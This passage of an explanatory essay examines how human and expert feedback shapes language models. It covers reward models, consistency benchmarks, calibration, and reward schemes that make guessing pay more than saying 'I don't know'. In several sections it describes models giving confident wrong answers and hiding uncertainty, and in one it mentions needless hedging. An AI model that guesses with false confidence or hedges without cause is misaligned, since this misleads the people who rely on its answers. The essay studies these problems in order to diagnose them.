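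The team dropped partial verdicts and kept a principle only if all the raters of an answer had made a similar point. This reduced 1.2 million extracted principles to about 100,000. More than a third of the non-partial verdicts were "no", so the comments contain many of the complaints that machine-written rubrics lack. When three volunteers checked 126 extractions, a majority supported 88.9% of them.

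The researchers then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to predict "yes" or "no" for a given answer and principle. The reward is log P(yes) − log P(no), which is 2.2 when the model gives "yes" a probability of 90% and 0 when "yes" and "no" are equally likely. They compared this model with a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on people's choices between the same answers. The last column gives the results when they used accuracy of information as the principle throughout, instead of choosing a principle to suit each part of the test.

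| | Choices between answers | Yes-or-no principles | Always "accuracy of information" |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench: overall | 78.5% | 83.6% | 81.9% |
| RM-Bench: hard pairs | 64.2% | 80.5% | 79.6% |
| RM-Bench: mathematics | 82.7% | 81.9% | 80.7% |
| JudgeBench: overall | 68.9% | 76.3% | 70.9% |
| JudgeBench: knowledge | 63.0% | 74.0% | 70.1% |
| JudgeBench: mathematics | 82.1% | 82.1% | 76.8% |

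The principles helped most on the hard pairs, which suggests that naming what to look for makes a reward model less influenced by length and formatting. They did not improve results in mathematics. Most of the gain on JudgeBench disappeared without a principle chosen for each category, so part of the improvement came from telling the reward model the type of question.

The team used a slower version, which reasons before it answers, to train Qwen3-32B. This raised the model's score on Arena Hard v2 from 44.0 to 55.6, while training with the Bradley–Terry model raised it to 47.5. But that benchmark and the two others the team used measure general helpfulness, as judged by other language models. None of the three tested whether the trained model had become more accurate in science or any other field.

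### A physics ranking with the wrong answers on top

*Enhancing LLMs for Physics Problem-Solving using Reinforcement Learning with Human-AI Feedback* (Anand, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) measured correctness, using small models that are long outdated. The researchers took about 8,100 high-school physics questions and collected six answers to each, one from the dataset and five from language models. GPT-4 ranked the six by the quality of their reasoning, after reading examples of how a person would rank answers. They then paired the best answer with the worst, the second with the fifth and the third with the fourth.

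| Correct answers out of 100 | After imitating worked solutions | After DPO | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 21 | 22 | 38 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 9 | 10 | 18 |

Mistral's gain with PPO is too large to be due to chance, but it barely improved with DPO, which shows that the same labels can have very different effects. However, the researchers describe the 100 questions only as a random subset of their dataset, so the model may have trained on some of them. Its wording also moved much closer to the reference solutions, as it would if it had memorised a few of them. GPT-4, which got 72 of the 100 questions right, did the ranking, so the labels reflected the knowledge of a much stronger model as well as human preferences.

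The paper's appendix includes one of the human rankings that GPT-4 learned from. The question was how much energy is equivalent to 252.5 grams of matter, which by E = mc² is 2.27 × 10¹⁶ joules. The person's top-ranked answer was too small by a factor of 100, and their second was too small by a factor of more than a million. They ranked the two answers with the right number third and fourth. In explaining the ranking, they praised how clearly the top answers define the terms of the equation and discuss types of energy, but didn't mention the numbers. This is only one example, but anyone could check this calculation on a calculator, whereas a person judging a diagnosis has no such easy check.

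### Correct replies that teach badly

In tutoring, a correct reply can still be a poor one. In *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*, Petukhova and Kochmar (2026) give the example of a student who says that 6 times 9 + 2 is 99. One reply explains that multiplication comes before addition and sets out the order of the steps. Another is "Great try! What was your first step?" The first reply scored 4.55 and the second 3.30 on a weighted measure of eight teaching qualities, but the human annotators preferred the second because it makes the student find the mistake.

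An answer key could not rank these replies, and even a rubric's scores differed from people's preferences, so preferences can supply information that automatic checks miss. To capture this information, Petukhova and Kochmar combined rankings from the weighted score with pairs in which Claude Sonnet 4 had improved a reply in one respect, such as locating the student's error. A reward model with 0.5 billion parameters, trained on this mixture, matched people's preferences on 74% of 414 test pairs, compared with 64% to 69% for larger reward models.

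The people involved had degrees in computer science or language processing, and weren't described as teachers. They had discussed their disagreements and agreed on an order of priorities, with factual correctness first. An experienced teacher might object that "Great try!" doesn't tell the student that 99 is wrong. The researchers didn't use the reward model to train a tutor, and no students took part, so it isn't known whether students would learn more from the replies it scores higher.

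### Law, and the market for experts

Neither *Rubrics as Rewards* nor the study by Mahmoud and colleagues included legal questions. Experts wrote rubrics for legal and financial reasoning for PRBench, a 2025 benchmark, but it tests models and doesn't show what training on lawyers' judgements would do. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, by Bansal, Amer and colleagues for a 2026 conference on AI in finance, applies expert-guided rubrics to training agents. None of these studies trained a model on lawyers' or physicians' choices between answers and then measured how often it was right about new cases.

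Companies are nevertheless buying a lot of expert work. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That averages about $130 per contractor per day and adds up to roughly $1.5 billion a year.

AI companies can measure privately whether expert data helps, and they would presumably stop paying for it if it did nothing, so their spending is some evidence that the work is useful for something. But a company may buy the data because its competitors do, or because a small chance of a better model is worth the price. It may also hire experts to test models rather than train them. A total payroll figure doesn't separate spending on rubrics from spending on example answers or preference labels, and it can't show whether the resulting models are more often correct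 or only give answers that experts like better.

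## Whether feedback makes answers consistent and confidence trustworthy

A model that answers 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt can still fail often at jobs that need an unbroken run of correct answers, as when a program reads eight invoices and adds them up. If the attempts are independent, all eight succeed only 0.98⁸, or 85%, of the time. Fifty in a row succeed 36% of the time.

Real failures are not independent. A model that misreads one kind of invoice will probably misread it every time. Asking again would usually correct a random slip, but not a mistake like that.

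### Sixteen correct answers in a row

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured how often leading models manage such runs on easy questions. The tasks include counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture, sorting lists and following simple formatting rules. The 544 prompts form 136 families of four, each made up of an original and three variants that change names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. The researchers ran each prompt six times and used the results to calculate the chance that a model would answer all four prompts in a family correctly on four attempts each, or 16 attempts in total.

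| | One attempt | At least one of four | All four | All 16 in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (Google) | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

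The five best models got 96% to 98% right on one attempt and averaged 85.8% on the last measure. If failures were independent, that average would have been about 60%, so the failures cluster heavily. GPT-6.2 Astra, an extreme case, got 97.5% of prompts right on all four attempts and 2.1% wrong on all four, with mixed results on only 0.4%. Asking it again would expose almost none of its mistakes, unless the wrong answers differed from one another.

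Its score drops to 92.4% mainly because each family has four prompts and failing one counts as failing the whole family. Among the 12 best models, in 61% to 85% of the families with any failure, the model failed on only one prompt and solved the other three on every attempt. A small change in wording or in a picture can therefore cause errors in a model that solves the original every time. Different companies' models also tend to fail on the same variant. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models tested failed the same prompt, giving 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts, while the other three prompts together produced 11 wrong answers. Checking an answer to that prompt against another company's model would have helped little.

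Errors in reading images account for 73% of the wrong answers. On the mathematical and algorithmic task families, which involve sums, sorting and rule-following, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3% over all 16 attempts and two Gemini models scored 97.5%. The best models are therefore now close to fully consistent on simple symbolic tasks, though results could differ on olympiad problems.

The figures probably overstate how often models fail on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model had already failed on. People also made mistakes. Individual raters got 90.8% of the original prompts right, even after the researchers had removed the ones that people found hard.

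The benchmark compares finished models, so it can't isolate the effect of human feedback. It shows that a developer can raise consistency without new training, by having the model reason longer. With only brief reasoning, GPT-6.2 Astra solved 97.9% of prompts at least once in four attempts, the same as with the most reasoning, but it solved only 90.7% on all four.

### How training narrows the range of answers

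Preference training and training on automatic checks both make a model produce the answers that earn the most reward more often. This makes its answers more consistent, whether those answers are right or wrong.

Suppose every question has two plausible answers. Before training, the model gives one of them in 70% of its attempts, and this favoured answer is correct on 70% of questions, so the model is well calibrated. Now suppose training teaches the model nothing about which answers are correct and only makes it choose the favoured answer more often, multiplying the odds of that answer by ten. The model then gives the favoured answer in 96% of its attempts.

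| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on a single attempt | 58% | 68% |
| Correct on all eight attempts | 4% | 50% |
| Wrong on all eight attempts | 2% | 21% |
| Correct on at least one of eight | 98% | 79% |

Accuracy has risen by ten percentage points and consistency has risen from almost zero to one half, although the model has learned no new facts. After training, each attempt works much like a majority vote over many attempts. Neither a vote nor this kind of training can raise accuracy above 70%, because the model's most common answer is wrong on the remaining questions. The model is also overconfident now, since it gives its most common answer 96% of the time and that answer is right only 70% of the time.

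A reward that teaches the model to recognise correct answers on new questions also changes which answer the model favours, so the 70% ceiling rises. In practice, developers get some mixture of the two effects and can't separate them using a single-attempt score.

GPT-6.2 Astra seems to improve on GPT-6 Astra mostly by solving prompts more consistently, rather than by solving more of them. The share of prompts solved on all four attempts rose from 94.9% to 97.5%, while the share solved at least once in four stayed at about 98%. But the latter could have risen by only about two percentage points, and the two models may differ in many ways besides their final training.

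### One attempt against many

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue and colleagues tested whether training with verifiable rewards adds ability or only draws out what a model already has. They compared trained models from several families with their base models, the versions from before that training, on mathematics, coding and reasoning about images. The trained models solved more problems when allowed one or a few attempts at each, but the base models solved more when allowed many.

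The last row of the table above shows this pattern. The researchers also found that the base models could already produce the reasoning in the trained models' solutions, and concluded that the base model limits what this training can achieve. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, could introduce new patterns of reasoning.

Luck explains some results of this kind. Answers on the AIME, the American competition used to test DeepSeek-R1, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right one 63% of the time. A base model that scatters its answers widely benefits more from lucky guesses than a trained one that repeats itself. Luck is a much weaker explanation for coding, where a program rarely passes proper tests by chance, yet Yue and colleagues report the same pattern there. In contrast, the largest code model that Bai and colleagues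 trained with conversational feedback kept its advantage even at 100 attempts.

The most direct reply is *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), whose title states the opposite position. A curriculum orders the training problems so that easier ones prepare the model for harder ones. This could matter if, for example, a problem needs two skills and the base model applies each correctly 1% of the time. The model would then solve the problem once in 10,000 attempts, so only 0.16% of training groups of 16 attempts would contain a success, and ordinary training would have almost nothing to reinforce. If easier problems first raised each skill to 50%, the model would solve the hard problem in 25% of attempts, and 99% of groups would contain a success.

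In 256 attempts, the base model would have had only a 2.5% chance of solving this problem, while the model trained on the curriculum would almost certainly solve it. That is a new ability by the test Yue and colleagues used. Their result is therefore better evidence about the training recipes of early 2025 than about reinforcement learning in general. AI systems have since proved theorems that nobody had proved before, so if base models do set a limit, it isn't low.

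### Guessing instead of declining

A model can be consistent and still give no sign that it doesn't know something. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures this with factual questions that a model may decline to answer. What it calls the hallucination rate, as Artificial Analysis (2025) defines it, is

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + declined questions)

Leading models differ widely in how often they guess on the questions they fail to answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives October 2026 rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a November rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, up from GPT-6 Astra's 50%, although the newer model was clearly more consistent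 on Humanity's First Exam.

The firm also publishes an overall score that adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives nothing for declining. Opus 5.5 has an overall score of 48 and a guessing rate of 50%, which together imply that it answers about 65% of the questions correctly. The table shows what the rates mean for 100 questions.

| | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
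|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 |

Opus 5.5 gives the most correct answers of the three, but also the most wrong ones. Compared with Carbon, it gives about 7 more correct answers and 13 more wrong ones. It is the better choice only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about 0.6 times the benefit of a correct one. This may be true when preparing for a quiz, but is unlikely when checking a drug dose.

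The guessing rate can rise even when a model improves, so it is risky to quote alone. If Opus 5.5 learned the correct answer to every question it now declines, it would be right 83% of the time and make no more mistakes than it does now, but its guessing rate would double to 100%.

Models that guess less sometimes also give fewer correct answers, but not always. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that on an earlier version of the test, Argon guessed on 15% of the questions it could not answer correctly, far less than its rivals, but was 5 points less accurate than its predecessor, Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the same version, the rate for OpenAI's models fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found no loss of accuracy. These are outside tests of finished models, so they don't show which part of the training caused these differences.

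A model that answers can still warn the reader that it is unsure. On Humanity's First Exam, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives on 39% of the prompts they failed, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. A second model that judged the same answers found less hedging, but the order of the companies was the same. Kelly and colleagues did not label the correct answers for hedging, so these figures can't show whether doubt from an Anthropic model is a useful warning or is just as common when the model is right.

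### GPT-4's calibration and the *Nature* study

The worry that feedback damages calibration goes back to GPT-4. OpenAI compared the probabilities that the model gave to the options in multiple-choice questions with how often those options were correct. The two generally matched in the pretrained model but matched less well after post-training, even though average exam scores barely changed. The example with two plausible answers shows one way this can happen: narrowing raises a well-calibrated 70% probability to 96%. OpenAI's post-training included more than human preferences, so the comparison doesn't establish that the preferences caused the change.

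Repeating this test requires access to a model from both before and after post-training, which outsiders don't have for the leading commercial models. Guessing rates can't replace the test because they measure only whether a model answered, so an answer with a stated confidence of 99% counts the same as one with 55%.

*Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, a 2024 *Nature* paper by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, compared older language models with larger ones that developers had also refined with methods such as RLHF. The newer models were more accurate. But they also avoided fewer questions, so a larger share of their failures were wrong answers rather than avoided questions, as OODA Loop's *Bigger AI chatbots more inclined to spew nonsense* reports. Suppose an old model gets 40 questions right and 10 wrong and avoids 50, while a new one gets 60 right and 35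 wrong and avoids 5. The new model is one and a half times as accurate but gives three and a half times as many wrong answers. According to *Scaled-up Instructable Model Become Less Reliable*, a summary of the study, these answers often looked sensible, and people frequently overlooked the errors on difficult questions.

The newer models were larger than the older ones and were also trained with more feedback, so the trend doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of examples of similar problems in models such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they describe these examples as anecdotal, and those models are now old.

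Other researchers' tests from 2026 measure much of the same behaviour. The share of failures that are wrong answers is the same as Artificial Analysis's guessing rate, at least for factual questions. That rate ranges from 4% to 59% among current models, so developers can clearly change how often models guess. The other two complaints in the *Nature* study have held up better. One was that rewording a question could change whether the answer was right, which is still true of the best models on Humanity's First Exam.

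The remaining complaint was that models don't fail where people would expect. Kelly and colleagues compared the difficulty of 19 types of task for people and for models, and found that tasks harder for people tended to be easier for models (a correlation of −0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models struggled with counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy. The researchers wrote the prompts to make models fail, which may exaggerate the contrast. Still, someone who checks a model's answers only on questions that seem hard may miss its errors on easy ones.

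### Making "I don't know" pay

Whether a model should guess depends on how the reward treats the three possible results. If a correct answer earns 1 while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average and declining earns nothing. Guessing always pays, however unlikely the answer. If a wrong answer costs 1 point, a guess with probability p of being right earns

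p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

which is above zero only when p is more than 50%. In general, with a penalty of k for a wrong answer, guessing pays when p is above k / (1 + k). A developer who wants answers only at 90% confidence or more should therefore set the penalty at 9.

The effect on training is easy to see with the GRPO algorithm, which compares answers within a group. Suppose a model responds to a hard question eight times, with one correct guess, four wrong guesses and three replies of "I don't know".

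| | Advantage with no penalty | Advantage with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guess | +2.65 | +1.98 |
| "I don't know" | −0.38 | +0.54 |
| Wrong guess | −0.38 | −0.90 |

The ordinary verifiable reward, which has no penalty for wrong answers, discourages a model from admitting ignorance, even though the developer never intended this. Training with it reduces "I don't know" replies exactly as much as it reduces wrong answers. Adding the penalty makes "I don't know" more common.

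Benchmarks give developers the same incentive. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the factual test, argues that most benchmarks reward guessing over declining to answer and so reinforce overconfidence during post-training. In the version of its own general index announced in October, Artificial Analysis (2026) gives 5% of the weight to not guessing and 10% to accuracy on the same questions.

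A penalty teaches a model when to answer, but not how to report that it is 70% sure. To teach that, the developer can ask for a confidence between 0 and 1 with each answer and reward the model for reporting it honestly. A penalty equal to the plain difference between the reported confidence and the outcome (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if it is wrong) has the same weakness as the reward for DeepSeek's prover, since the model does best by claiming certainty. The table compares this penalty with one equal to the squared difference, for a model that is right 70% of the time.

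| Confidence reported | Average penalty if it equals the difference | Average penalty if it equals the difference squared |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

With the squared difference, the model does best to report the true 70%, and the same holds for any other level of confidence.

With the squared penalty alone, a model could avoid any loss by giving absurd answers with 0% confidence. Adding 1 point for a correct answer fixes this. A model that is right with probability p and reports p as its confidence then earns p − p(1 − p), or p², on average, so it scores higher when it finds an answer that is more likely to be right. This method only works when the answer can be checked, which limits it to questions with an answer key, a test, a proof checker or a very good judge.

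### How raters treat admitted doubt

Human ratings contain no fixed penalty for mistakes. A wrong answer costs the model something only if the rater notices the error. Suppose that raters prefer an answer to "I don't know" unless they spot a mistake in it, and that they spot mistakes with probability d. A guess that is right with probability p then wins this share of its comparisons with "I don't know":

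p + (1 − p)(1 − d)

If raters notice every error, a guess beats "I don't know" more than half the time only when its chance of being right, p, is above 50%, just as with the penalty of 1. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers noticed about 57% of the errors in cautiously worded answers. At that rate, a guess wins more than half the time whenever p is above 12%. They noticed only about 9% of the errors in assertive answers, so an assertive guess would beat "I don't know" in about 91% of comparisons even if it were always wrong.

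Real raters are more complex than this, and some value candour. But the raters in that study marked answers down more for refusing than for any other fault, so raters left to their own judgement seem more likely to mark down expressions of doubt than to reward them.

Telling raters to reward humility can reverse this, but it probably also caused InstructGPT's needless hedging about the cannonball and the pumpkin. Expressions of doubt help the reader only if they appear more often when the model is wrong. Raters who don't know which answers are wrong can't teach the model to do this, because they can only reward the tone.
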